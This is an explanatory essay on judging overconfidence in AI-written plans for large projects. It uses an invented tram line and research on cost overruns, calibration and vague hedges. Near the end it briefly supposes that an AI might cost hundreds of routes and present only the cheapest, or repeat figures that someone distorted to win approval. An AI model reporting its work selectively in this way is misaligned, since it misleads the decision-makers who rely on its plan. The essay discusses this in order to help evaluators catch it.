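# Detecting overconfidence in AI-generated plans for large-scale interventions

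## What it means for a plan to overstate its certainty

A plan for a large intervention, such as a new transport line or a health service reform, sets out the proposed actions, their cost, how long they would take and their expected effects. A plan is overconfident when it expresses more certainty about these things than the available evidence supports. AI models can now write such plans in full, and most of the vocabulary for judging them comes from some fifty years of research on overconfidence in human planners and forecasters.

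In an invented example, an AI proposes a tram line for a city of one million people. It estimates the cost at £1.0bn, with an 80% chance that the final figure will lie between £0.95bn and £1.10bn. The line is to open in five years and carry 20 million trips in its first full year. All this depends on five steps, each labelled "90% likely".

### What a plan asserts

Every plan contains a forecast of what will happen if it is carried out and another, often unwritten, of what will happen if it isn't. The promised benefit is the difference between the two. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, calls the forecast without the plan "business as usual". Things will still change under business as usual, since people and public bodies will go on pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. Results that would have happened anyway are "deadweight", and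 only what the intervention adds counts in its favour.

So the 20 million tram trips mean little on their own. Suppose the city's public transport would carry 120 million trips that year with the tram and 112 million without it, because 12 million of the tram trips would otherwise have been bus trips. The tram then adds 8 million trips. If the 120 million is right but the buses alone would have carried 5% more than the AI assumed, the tram adds only 2.4 million, 70% less. A modest error in either total causes a large error in the difference, and a narrow range for the total with the tram does not make up for a careless guess at the total without it. That guess can't be checked against what happens later, because nobody can observe the city without the tram once it is running.

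### Too hopeful, too precise

The tram's cost estimate can go wrong in two separate ways. Optimism bias shifts the central estimate in the favourable direction: costs too low, benefits too high, dates too early. Overprecision makes the range too narrow, or puts a probability too close to 0 or 1, for what anyone knows. Suppose the best forecast available from today's evidence has a middle value of £1.3bn and an 80% range of £1.0bn to £1.9bn. Here is how other forecasts compare with it:

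| Forecast of the tram's cost | Central estimate | 80% range | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | £1.3bn | £1.0bn to £1.9bn | None |
| Shifted down | £1.0bn | £0.7bn to £1.6bn | Optimism bias only |
| Squeezed | £1.3bn | £1.25bn to £1.40bn | Overprecision only |
| The AI's plan | £1.0bn | £0.95bn to £1.10bn | Both |

The shifted forecast has a range of the right width, but it is centred too low. Costs will exceed its upper end more often than the one time in ten it allows, and will almost never fall below its lower end. The squeezed forecast is centred correctly, but its range is so narrow that costs will usually fall outside it, either above or below. The two errors also need different corrections. Adding 30% to every figure in the AI's plan would raise the central estimate to £1.3bn but leave a range of about £1.24bn to £1.43bn, which is still far too narrow.

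Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for three different faults, until *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguished them. "Overestimation" means thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Optimism bias in a plan is a form of overestimation. "Overplacement" is an unwarranted belief that you did better than other people. "Overprecision" means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value of quantities such as the length of the Nile. Those ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

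A tram plan shows overplacement when it reports that other cities' trams went over budget but predicts, without good reason, that its own line won't. If comparable lines averaged 30% over budget and the plan predicts no overrun, the predicted advantage is 30 percentage points. If the line then finishes 20% over budget, the actual advantage is 10 points and the overplacement is 20 points.

The three forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 people a series of ten-question quizzes. On the hard ones, people averaged 0.71 correct answers and believed they had 1.50; on the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64. The proposed explanation is that people have only a rough idea of how they did, so their guesses drift towards what they had expected beforehand, which is too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. People can therefore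 overestimate their performance without being vain, and can also underestimate it. Overprecision was more consistent in the research Moore and Healy reviewed, where different ways of asking the question made it larger or smaller but did not reverse it. This gives an evaluator a reason to check first whether a range is too narrow, even where the central estimate looks sensible.

Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision are the same thing when someone gives a probability of being right on a single item. If the right figure for one of the tram's five "90% likely" steps is 70%, the plan is both too hopeful and too sure about that step, and an evaluator can't separate the two errors. With a range for a cost or a date, the evaluator can consider separately whether the estimate is too optimistic and whether the range is too narrow.

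### Calibration and its vocabulary

A planner is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims come true. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should come true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from 2025 and earlier were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time.

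For quantities, the planner gives a prediction interval (which many writers call a confidence interval), a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a study in which the finance chiefs of large US companies gave 80% intervals for the next year's stock market return. 67% of the actual returns fell outside these intervals, so coverage was 33% instead of 80%.

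Budgets often use a single point instead of an interval. P50 is the value that the outcome has a 50% chance of not exceeding, and P80 is the same for an 80% chance. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, uses "confidence level" for the same idea, meaning the probability that a programme will cost no more than its estimate. A budget set at P50 will be too small half the time, even if the forecast behind it is perfect. An 80% interval normally leaves out 10% at each end, so its top is P90, not P80. The AI's £1.10bn is the top of such an interval, so the plan allows a 10% chance of a higher cost.

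Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose a city agency gives each of its ten projects a 70% chance of finishing on time, and seven do. The agency is perfectly calibrated, but it has told the mayor nothing about which projects to worry about. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Another agency gives 95% to the seven projects that finish on time and 60% to the three that do not. It discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since none of the projects it gave 60% finished on time. Its forecasts need correcting, but they are more useful to the mayor because they show which projects are more likely to be late.

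### The inside view and the planning fallacy

Plans often err in the same direction. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a paper in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky traced the problem to forecasters' choice of evidence. A forecaster can use "singular" information, meaning the details of the case at hand, or "distributional" information, meaning how similar cases turned out. People rely on singular information even when it is scant and distributional information is available. The result is the planning fallacy, which Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) describe as confidence that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late.

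Plans overstate their certainty partly because people underestimate how likely it is that at least one thing will go wrong. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Adding time for delays seldom helps enough, because people start from the original date and do not move far from it. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take, rather than trying to list the ways in which this one could fail.

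They called the two approaches "internal" and "external", now known as the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) attributes overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios. Kahneman describes the best-known case in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. About a year in, the members estimated how long the rest would take, and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development, gave a figure much like everyone else's. Kahneman then asked him about comparable teams. According to a textbook chapter called *The outside view*, Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, that the others had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The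 project took eight years. Fox had known how comparable teams fared but hadn't used that knowledge in his estimate. An AI can make the same mistake if it has read about a thousand tram lines but estimates the cost of one from its parts.

The same habit narrows ranges as well as shifting them. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people's 98% intervals typically miss the true value more than 25% of the time. One cause is anchoring, in which people settle on a best guess first and then set the extremes too close to it. Another is what they called conditionality, in which people base an estimate on unstated assumptions. An expert estimating a firm's revenue assumes normal conditions, and so leaves war or depression out of the range. In the tram plan, the unstated assumption might be that control of the council will not change, or that the route will not change after the public consultation.

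### When the error is deliberate

A cost estimate can be too low because of an honest mistake or because of strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of a forecast to win approval. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

In 2003, Flyvbjerg publicly debated Kahneman and Lovallo over how much of the error in forecasts is deliberate. Flyvbjerg argued that overruns had gone on for decades, and that experts making honest mistakes should have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that people learn so readily. Flyvbjerg reports that he and Kahneman later agreed that both honest error and deliberate distortion play a part, and that distortion matters more as the money and political pressure grow. Outcome data cannot easily settle the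 proportions, because both theories predict costs above forecast and benefits below. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it, which is some evidence that incentives don't fully explain the errors.

Others reject the emphasis on bias altogether and attribute overruns to scope changes and complexity. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) answer one such critique and defend, among other things, their finding that 86% of transport projects went over budget. The dispute matters less for detecting overconfidence than its intensity suggests. If the scope of tram projects usually grows, a cost range that ignores that growth is too narrow, whoever is right about the cause of overruns.

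Motive matters more when choosing a remedy. The record of similar projects may help an honest planner, but it won't help somebody who already knows it and wants the tram anyway. When an AI writes the plan, the motive may belong to the person who asked for it. Selection can also have the same effect as dishonesty. Flyvbjerg observes that the projects that look best on paper tend to be those with the largest underestimates of cost. An AI can draft fifty versions of a plan in an afternoon, and a client who picks the cheapest will tend to pick one that underestimates its cost, even if the fifty estimates are unbiased on average.

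### What one outcome can show

Suppose the city builds the tram and it costs £1.2bn, outside the plan's 80% interval of £0.95bn to £1.10bn. Even a perfectly calibrated planner misses its 80% intervals one time in five. Suppose an evaluator is undecided between two views of the AI: either its 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes, or they do as badly as the finance chiefs' and contain 33%. A miss has a probability of 20% on the first view and 67% on the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 3.35, which is evidence of overconfidence but well short of proof. A final cost of £2bn would be much stronger evidence, because hardly any forecast that puts 80% of its probability between £0.95bn and £1.10bn leaves a real chance of that. The failure of a step that the plan had called certain would also be much stronger evidence.

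The usual solution is to collect more outcomes, which takes an afternoon with quiz questions. Weather forecasters collect enough over their careers. Kahneman and Tversky noted that forecasters' intervals for the next day's temperature held almost exactly the right share of outcomes, and attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback. Large interventions offer neither. A city may build one tram line in a generation. The first full year of ridership is six years off, and by then the AI that wrote the plan will almost certainly be out of use. The council will also alter the route during the project, so the forecast will no longer quite describe the line that gets built. Nobody can repeat the project under the same conditions to check whether a bad result was bad luck.

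An evaluator should therefore ask separately whether present evidence justifies the certainty stated in a plan and whether the planner is calibrated in general.

Reviewers can check whether a plan's interval is too narrow before construction begins. Kahneman and Tversky offered a rough test. If an interval of width c covers a given share of similar past cases, and the planner's forecasts correlate with outcomes at ρ, the corresponding interval for the new case should have width c√(1 − ρ²), under the standard assumptions of a linear relation and bell-shaped distributions. A correlation of 0.4 makes the interval only 8% narrower. If the 80% cost interval for comparable tram lines is £0.9bn wide and the AI's is £0.15bn wide, the implied correlation is about 0.99. Tram costs are not bell-shaped, so this figure is approximate, but adjusting for that would not make it believable without a remarkable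 forecasting record.

Answering the second question requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. Even a good record would not show that the tram plan's certainty is justified, because a planner that is too cautious about roads and too sure about trams can look well calibrated when its forecasts for both are combined.

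## How large plans have turned out

Large plans written by AI are too new to have a track record, so an evaluator has to start from plans that people wrote. Researchers have compared planned results with actual results for thousands of these. Most went over budget, but the size of the overrun depends on the kind of project and perhaps on who checked the estimate. There is much less evidence on benefits than on costs.

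### Construction and IT

Bent Flyvbjerg's database of large projects is probably the broadest of its kind. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, it holds more than 16,000 projects, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants, in over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. Of these projects, 91.5% finished over budget, late or both. Fewer than 1% kept to budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits. If both figures cover the same projects, fewer than one in eight of those that met budget and schedule also delivered the benefits.

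The mean cost overrun is 62%, but overruns vary widely by type of project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, gather mean overruns from several studies: 40% for rail, 73% for IT, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. Across 25 types of project, the means range from 1% to 238%. Schedules also slip, by an average of 23% in transport and 45% for dams. If the £1.0bn tram overran by the rail mean, it would cost £1.4bn, above the £1.10bn at the top of the AI's range.

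The mean overrun is a poor guide to how a typical IT project turns out. strategy+business reports that 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and that those projects overrun by 447% on average. They add about 80 percentage points to the overall mean (18% of 447). Since the overall mean is 73%, the other 82% of projects must have finished about 9% under budget on average, if both figures describe the same set. So most IT projects do fairly well, and a minority go disastrously wrong. At least 80% of projects overrun by 50% or less, so the mean overrun is above P80. A government that gave each of many similar-sized IT projects a P80 budget would have enough money for four in five of them but would still overspend in total.

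Cost overrun figures depend on which estimate the researchers start from. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the time of the decision to build, adjust for inflation and leave out interest payments. On that basis, transport projects overran by 28% on average. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, whose 2018 critique they were answering, would start from the budget at the signing of the contract, which comes later and usually shows a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that baseline for judging a contractor. But a council deciding whether to build needs to know how reliable its current estimate is, and the contract is signed only after that decision. The AI's tram plan comes even before the decision to build. Estimates usually become more accurate as a project goes on, so published overruns may understate how inaccurate a first proposal will be.

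Missing records can also distort estimates of cost overruns. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, researched 51 transport projects by hand and found that 65% went over budget, with a mean overrun of 52%. It also used a consultancy's data on 542 projects, in which only 34% went over, with a mean overrun of 24%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that the institute removed 56 of those projects because their overruns were larger than any in the hand-collected set, and that it assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects that lacked data on early costs. They admit that their own sample is probably unrepresentative too, but they expect it to make projects look better than they were, because well-run projects tend to keep better accounts and the managers of bad ones have reason not to share theirs.

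### Traffic and ridership

Fewer studies check how many people used the finished road or railway. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks’ Infrastructure Appraisals*, compares averages published by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester in 2021 with those for projects financed by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank:

| Projects | Cost compared with estimate | Traffic or benefits compared with forecast |
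|---|---|---|
| Roads (Flyvbjerg and Bester) | +24% | −4% |
| Rail (Flyvbjerg and Bester) | +40% | −34% |
| Roads (development banks) | +10.9% | +5.1% |
| Other transport (development banks) | +10.6% | +2.4% |

Road traffic came close to forecast in both sets. Rail did much worse in Flyvbjerg and Bester's set, where the errors in cost and demand compound each other. If the tram cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers, it would cost £1.4bn and carry 13.2 million trips in its first full year, raising the construction cost per annual trip from £50 to £106. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that conventional methods typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%.

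In the development banks' non-road projects, traffic fell short of the forecast more than twice as often as it exceeded it. In a few projects, however, traffic exceeded the forecast by so much that the average difference between actual and forecast traffic was above zero. That average makes the forecasts look slightly cautious, even though most were too high.

### Development projects

The development banks also estimate whether a project was worth its cost, which matters more than whether it kept to budget. They use the economic rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's benefits to society equal its costs. A project is worth building if its return exceeds the bank's own discount rate, often 12%. The banks calculate the return before approval and again about a year after completion.

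Parra López collected 574 transport projects from three banks, with completion reports from 2000 to 2024. The average estimated return on World Bank road projects was 35.6% at approval and 37.6% at completion. For the World Bank's other transport projects, the average went from 29.9% to 29.0%. None of the differences between project averages at approval and completion was statistically significant for any of the three banks. An earlier World Bank evaluation found that returns fell short of expectations in the 1970s and 1980s but that the gap later narrowed, for reasons nobody fully understands.

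Parra López attributes the small gap in returns to forecasting errors that offset one another, with higher traffic than expected making up for delays and extra costs. Road projects finished 21 months late on average and other projects almost 25 months late, and costs ran over by about 11%. Of the World Bank's transport projects other than roads, 64% had a lower return at completion than at approval. The return was too low to justify building 8% of them, compared with 16% of such projects at the Asian Development Bank.

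The estimates of returns at completion are partly forecasts. When a road has been open for a year, the World Bank still has to guess most of the benefits from decades of future traffic. Return estimates also exist only for projects whose benefits someone could count. The bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that the share of projects justified by cost-benefit analysis had been falling for decades, partly because the method was hard to apply. Within those limits, the returns have been high. Vagliasindi, Lall and Su (2026) report a mean of 24% and a median of 18.5% for 2,500 World Bank infrastructure projects over six decades. A project can therefore go over budget and still be well worth building. In Parra López's sample, cost overruns had almost no correlation with whether the return rose or fell.

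National governments seem to do worse. Parra López cites a French review in which 10 of 13 transport projects were less profitable than expected, and a Spanish one in which three of four high-speed rail corridors cost society more than they were worth.

Donors also rate their own finished projects, and a plan may cite these ratings as evidence that its approach works. *Minding the Gap* (Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon, 2023) compared ratings from eight donors with national outcomes such as school enrolment, infant mortality and access to water and energy, controlling for the amount of aid and for other characteristics of the country. More aid was associated with modestly better outcomes. Higher ratings were not associated with better outcomes in education, health or energy, and in water and sanitation they were associated with slightly worse ones. Higher ratings went with better outcomes only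 in fiscal management, where the outcome was tax revenue as a share of GDP.

One likely reason is that a rating mainly records whether a project met its own stated objectives, which favours projects with modest objectives. National statistics can miss a project's success, since a project can succeed in two districts without changing a country's infant mortality. Goldemberg and colleagues reply that these statistics do change with the amount of aid, so they should also change with its quality if the ratings measured it. The gap between ratings and results was largest for big projects in countries with weak institutions. An evaluator should therefore give little weight to a claim that "similar programmes were rated satisfactory". The finding also weakens one of Parra López's checks, which used World Bank ratings to judge whether projects with missing data differed from the rest.

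### Savings from a health reform

In 2010, the US government created the Center for Medicare & Medicaid Innovation to test new ways of delivering and paying for health care, mostly in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The Congressional Budget Office (2023), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, checked its forecast of what the centre would save. Its 2010 method implied a net saving of $2.8bn for 2011 to 2020. It now estimates that the centre added $5.4bn to federal spending in those years.

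The forecast of the centre's running costs was good, at $7.5bn against an actual $7.9bn. Almost all of the error was in the health care savings, which the office had forecast at $10.3bn and now estimates at $2.6bn. The centre could largely control its own spending, but the savings depended on how doctors and hospitals responded. The tram plan has a similar division between the cost of construction and the number of people who choose to ride.

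The Congressional Budget Office gives three likely reasons for the error. First, it had expected the centre to keep finding schemes that saved money and to expand them at a steady rate. Only six of the 49 schemes with published evaluations produced statistically significant savings, and officials approved four for expansion. Second, nearly all the schemes were voluntary, so providers could join the ones they expected to profit from and leave if they lost money. Third, as the schemes multiplied, some gave the same providers conflicting incentives. A reviewer in 2010 could have asked what would happen if only providers who expected to profit signed up, even without knowing how many schemes would succeed.

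The assumption of steady expansion would have caused a much larger error in later years. For 2021 to 2030, the 2010 method gives a net saving of $77.5bn, but the office now expects a net cost of $1.3bn.

The "actual" saving is also an estimate. The Congressional Budget Office added up evaluations of varying precision and could not count any wider changes the centre may have caused in American health care. A single forecast also cannot show that the office is usually too optimistic.

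### Unemployment and the 2009 stimulus

In January 2009, Barack Obama's economic advisers forecast the effect of a stimulus package of a little over $775bn. They expected US unemployment at the end of 2010 to be about 8.8% without the package and 7.0% with it, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

Unemployment was soon higher than either forecast. The advisers had expected it to peak at about 8% with the package, but Barnow, Cai and colleagues report in *Implementation of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* that it peaked at 10%, in October 2009. The advisers may have been wrong about how bad the economy would be without the plan (the baseline), about how much the plan would help, or both. The miss therefore did not prove critics' claim that the stimulus had failed.

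Unless the stimulus destroyed jobs, at least part of the error must have been in the baseline, because actual unemployment was higher than the advisers had forecast for an economy with no stimulus. If the stimulus had no effect, the baseline forecast was too low by that difference. If the stimulus worked exactly as promised, the whole error came from the baseline.

Christina Romer, one of the forecast's two authors, later told the Economic Club that revised statistics showed a decline in late 2008 about twice as large as the preliminary figures had indicated. Federal Reserve staff also underestimated the downturn. In December 2008 they forecast that unemployment would peak at 8.2%, probably assuming a much smaller stimulus, according to Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic...*. Equitable Growth calculates that the full package would have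 lowered the Fed's forecast to about 6.7%. Obama's advisers were therefore more pessimistic than the Fed's staff, though still too optimistic, so it is hard to explain their baseline as an attempt to sell the stimulus.

The effect of the plan is harder to judge. Many later evaluations ran an economic model with and without the stimulus, and *Did the Stimulus Stimulate?* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2011) points out that such results could have been written before the money was spent. The paper compares states instead. Because the worst-hit states might have received more money, it uses only the differences in spending associated with the seniority of each state's House members, assuming that seniority is unrelated to the local economy. This method suggested one extra job for every $170,000 spent. A second method, which followed each state's spending from month to month, suggested one for about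 every $400,000.

Feyrer and Sacerdote conclude that the stimulus had a modestly smaller effect than the advisers had predicted. But the prediction was well within the margin of error of their estimate, which probably missed some jobs because money spent in one state also creates work in others. The evidence that the advisers made a large error in the baseline is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they misjudged the effect.

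The advisers also gave a range for the number of jobs, 3.3 to 4.1 million, with the top only 24% higher than the bottom. They warned of considerable uncertainty and attached no probability to the range, but it still looks much too narrow for what anyone could have known in January 2009. Even with actual spending and employment data, Feyrer and Sacerdote produced two estimates of the cost per job that differed by a factor of more than two.

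### Optimism bias or overprecision?

That range is unusual, because most of the record compares a single estimate with a single outcome. A mean overrun of 40% for rail shows optimism bias but not overprecision, because the planners in these data gave no range that the outcome could fall outside. The same is true of the ridership shortfalls, the World Bank's returns and the Medicare savings. Direct evidence of overprecision must come from forecasters who stated ranges or probabilities, such as the finance chiefs who gave 80% intervals for stock market returns.

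The spread of past outcomes can still show how wide a new plan's range should be. Since 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, the top of an 80% interval (P90) for a typical IT project should be more than 50% above the estimate. An IT plan with a P90 only 10% above the estimate, like the tram's, would need very good evidence that the project was safer than most.

The development banks' expected returns were about right on average, but many projects did much better or much worse than expected. An AI that learned from those projects could get the central estimate right and still be badly overconfident about any one of them if it gave too narrow a range of outcomes.

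### Why the estimates were wrong

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute cost underestimates to psychological and political bias. They accept that changes of scope, difficult ground and bad weather push up costs, but they don't accept these as the root cause, because planners have known about such problems for generations and still underestimate them. They argue that if the errors were honest and random, estimates would be too high about as often as too low. They tested transport projects for this pattern and rejected the hypothesis that overestimates are as common as underestimates (p < 0.001).

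Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed forecasters who said they had revised their figures repeatedly until their superiors were satisfied. One planner had raised the ridership forecast and lowered the cost forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff's forecasts. Interviews like these establish that deliberate distortion happens, but not how much of the average overrun it explains.

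Parra López puts more weight on incentives than on psychology. Development banks appraise projects that governments want, and they must publish reports on the results. National ministries often promote, finance and appraise the same project, and their forecasts have been less accurate. This fits the theory that planners distort figures when they gain by it. But the banks' forecasts may also have done better because the banks seldom finance very complex projects such as high-speed rail, and because traffic often grows faster than expected in the countries where they work. In the Medicare forecast, moreover, an agency with no project of its own to promote overstated savings fourfold.

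An AI could inherit either fault. If it learned to plan from proposals written to win approval, its training data will contain many more forecasts than records of results. It could then repeat the proposals' optimism, including figures that someone deliberately lowered, without having any motive to mislead. An AI told to "make the case for a tram under £1.1bn" is in much the same position as Wachs's planner, so an evaluator should ask to see the client's request.

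According to a summary by Cantarelli and colleagues, Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and their colleagues argue that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight explain overruns better than systematic bias does. They say that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and that some individual biases may cancel out because many people work on the estimate for a large project.

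Flyvbjerg and colleagues' test is a serious problem for any theory in which errors fall evenly on both sides, but less of one for the idea of complexity itself, because surprises in construction are lopsided. Bad ground can double the cost of a tunnel, which is far more than good ground could save. An honest engineer who estimates what a project will cost if nothing unusual happens will therefore come out too low most of the time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would presumably answer that an engineer who still does this after many overruns is biased, in which case the two sides partly disagree about what "bias" means. Cantarelli and colleagues call the science "far from settled", and their view carries some weight because they include people who have written with each side. Chantal Cantarelli signed the 2018 reply to Love, and Jeffrey Pinto wrote a 2022 paper with Ika and Love that blames bias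 and error together.

If complexity is the main cause, a more capable AI may not do much better. It can read every published report on tram construction and still not know about an unmapped sewer under the high street. To reflect that uncertainty, its plan would need a wide range of estimates, and an evaluator should be more suspicious of a narrow range than of a low central estimate.

In 2013, Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau proposed a third explanation, that choosing the projects that look cheapest favours those whose costs were underestimated. This requires neither bias nor lopsided surprises. Suppose two tram routes would each really cost £1.2bn, but the estimates are £1.0bn for one and £1.4bn for the other. The estimates are right on average, but the city builds the route that looks cheaper, and it goes 20% over budget. Nobody discovers that the other estimate was too high, because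 the city doesn't build that route. With three equally expensive routes and errors equally likely in either direction, the cheapest-looking one would go over budget seven times in eight, which is close to the 86% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for transport.

Selection has a weaker effect when routes differ in their true costs, as real ones do, and it cannot explain why planners admit to changing their figures. But it does undermine the test for random error, because that test covers only projects that somebody chose to build. Some of Parra López's results also fit the selection explanation. Projects with the highest expected returns tended to fall short, while those that had only just qualified tended to do better than expected. Random errors would produce this pattern, because the highest estimates are more likely to be too high by chance. If appraisers had been inflating weak projects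 to get them approved, the projects that had only just qualified should have fallen furthest short of their estimates.

A client who picks the cheapest of many AI drafts makes the same kind of selection. The AI may already have done this itself, by costing hundreds of routes and presenting only the cheapest. The evaluator should ask how many versions the AI produced and what each was expected to cost.

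## Turning a plan into claims that can be checked

An evaluator can't check an eighty-page plan as a whole, but only needs to check its key claims, which are the ones that would change the decision to adopt the plan if they were false. The predicted number of trips is a key claim for the tram, but most details, such as the colour of the seats, don't need checking. Each key claim has to be specific enough that a supporter and an opponent of the tram would later agree on whether it came true.

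### The claim table

Suppose the summary of the AI's tram plan contains this passage:

> The line will open in five years and cost £1.0bn (80% interval £0.95bn to £1.10bn). It will carry 20 million trips in its first full year and is likely to cut car traffic into the centre by 10%. Fares should cover running costs by the third full year. The line will bring new life to the eastern districts. The project depends on five steps, each 90% likely: a government grant, legal powers to build, relocation of pipes and cables, delivery of the trams, and safety approval.

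The evaluator copies each key claim word for word, then records the quantity, the date, the population (the people, places or items that the figure covers), the baseline, the probability, and the source that will show whether the claim was right. If the plan cites a study for the claim, the evaluator records that too, but checking whether the study supports the claim is a separate step. In the table below, years are counted from the council's vote to build.

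| Quantity | Date | Population | Baseline | Probability | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost of £0.95bn to £1.10bn | Final accounts, about year 7 | Track, trams, depot, moved pipes and cables | Prices in the year of the vote | 80% | City's audited accounts |
| Opening to paying passengers | End of year 5 | Whole route | Date of the vote | None stated | Operator's timetable |
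| 20 million trips | Year 6 | All boardings, including free passes | Not given | None stated | Passenger counters on the trams |
| 10% less car traffic | Not given | Cars entering the centre on weekdays | Not given | "Likely" | City's traffic counters |
| Fares at least equal to running costs | Year 8 | Whole line | Running costs without loan interest | "Should" | Operator's audited accounts |
| Award of the government grant | Not given | Full amount requested | No grant so far | 90% | Ministry's published decision |

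The other four steps each need their own row. The evaluator supplies some of the entries, because the passage doesn't define which cars or costs count. The client should agree to these definitions before construction starts, since afterwards each side will prefer the definitions that suit it.

The entries marked "not given" show where the plan is too vague to be proved wrong. A 10% cut in car traffic could mean 10% below today's level or 10% below the level without the tram. If traffic would grow by 8% without the tram, the second reading means traffic would be only about 3% below today's level.

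The sentence about new life in the eastern districts has no quantity. If the council would build the tram anyway, the evaluator can ignore it. If regeneration is the main reason for the line, the evaluator should ask the AI for a countable measure, such as the number of jobs within 500 metres of the stops, and list the claim as uncheckable until it gets one.

It also helps to record the value at which the decision would change. Suppose the tram is worth building if it carries at least 14 million trips. A result of 19 million would then miss the forecast but still justify building the tram. The council most needs to know the chance of fewer than 14 million trips, which the plan doesn't give.

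### Numbers, hedges and flat assertions

Claims with numbers are the easiest to record, but the numbers still need definitions. The plan gives a 90% chance of winning the grant but no deadline, so nobody could call the claim wrong until the city stopped applying. The evaluator also has to find out whether the cost interval allows for inflation.

A flat assertion such as "will carry 20 million trips" is harder to interpret. The AI may mean that 20 million is its middle estimate, with an even chance of fewer trips, or that the line is almost certain to carry at least that many. The evaluator should write "none stated" rather than 100%, then check how the rest of the plan uses the figure. If the budget spends the fares from all 20 million trips and sets nothing aside for a shortfall, the plan relies on the figure as if it were certain.

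Hedges such as "likely" do express uncertainty, but readers disagree about how much. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put a percentage on each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the answers:

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will happen | 100% | 91% to 100% |
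| Almost certain | 95% | 90% to 99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |

People agree fairly well on what phrases for near-certainty mean, and much less on phrases for the middle of the scale. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread, and its median was above the 40% to 50% that Kucharski gives as its official British meaning. The participants were mostly highly educated native English speakers from Britain and the United States, so other readers may interpret the phrases differently. "Should" was not tested, but it is worse than "likely" for this purpose because it can express a duty or a hope as well as a forecast.

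Official definitions of "likely" also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 60% to 90% at NATO and 66% to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that printing the IPCC's scale beside the text helped only a little in experiments.

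Context changes the meaning too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. Context affects experts too. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. A 10% chance of setting off an avalanche may well seem high to somebody about to ski the slope.

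An AI's hedges may not match human usage. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled typical human values for 115 expressions and used them to convert the hedges of two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, into probabilities. The converted hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but GPT-4o's did worse than chance on one set of school maths problems. The models often used "possible" when they were much surer than a person using the word would be. Duan and colleagues got better results when they fitted a value to each expression based on how often the model's answers were right. This works for quiz questions, but it can't yet be done for tram lines because no AI has made enough "likely" claims about them with known outcomes.

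For the traffic claim, the evaluator should keep the word "likely" in the table, note a range of 60% to 85% beside it, and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends. If it wouldn't, the AI has to supply a number, which will also need checking.

### How the writing affects the reader

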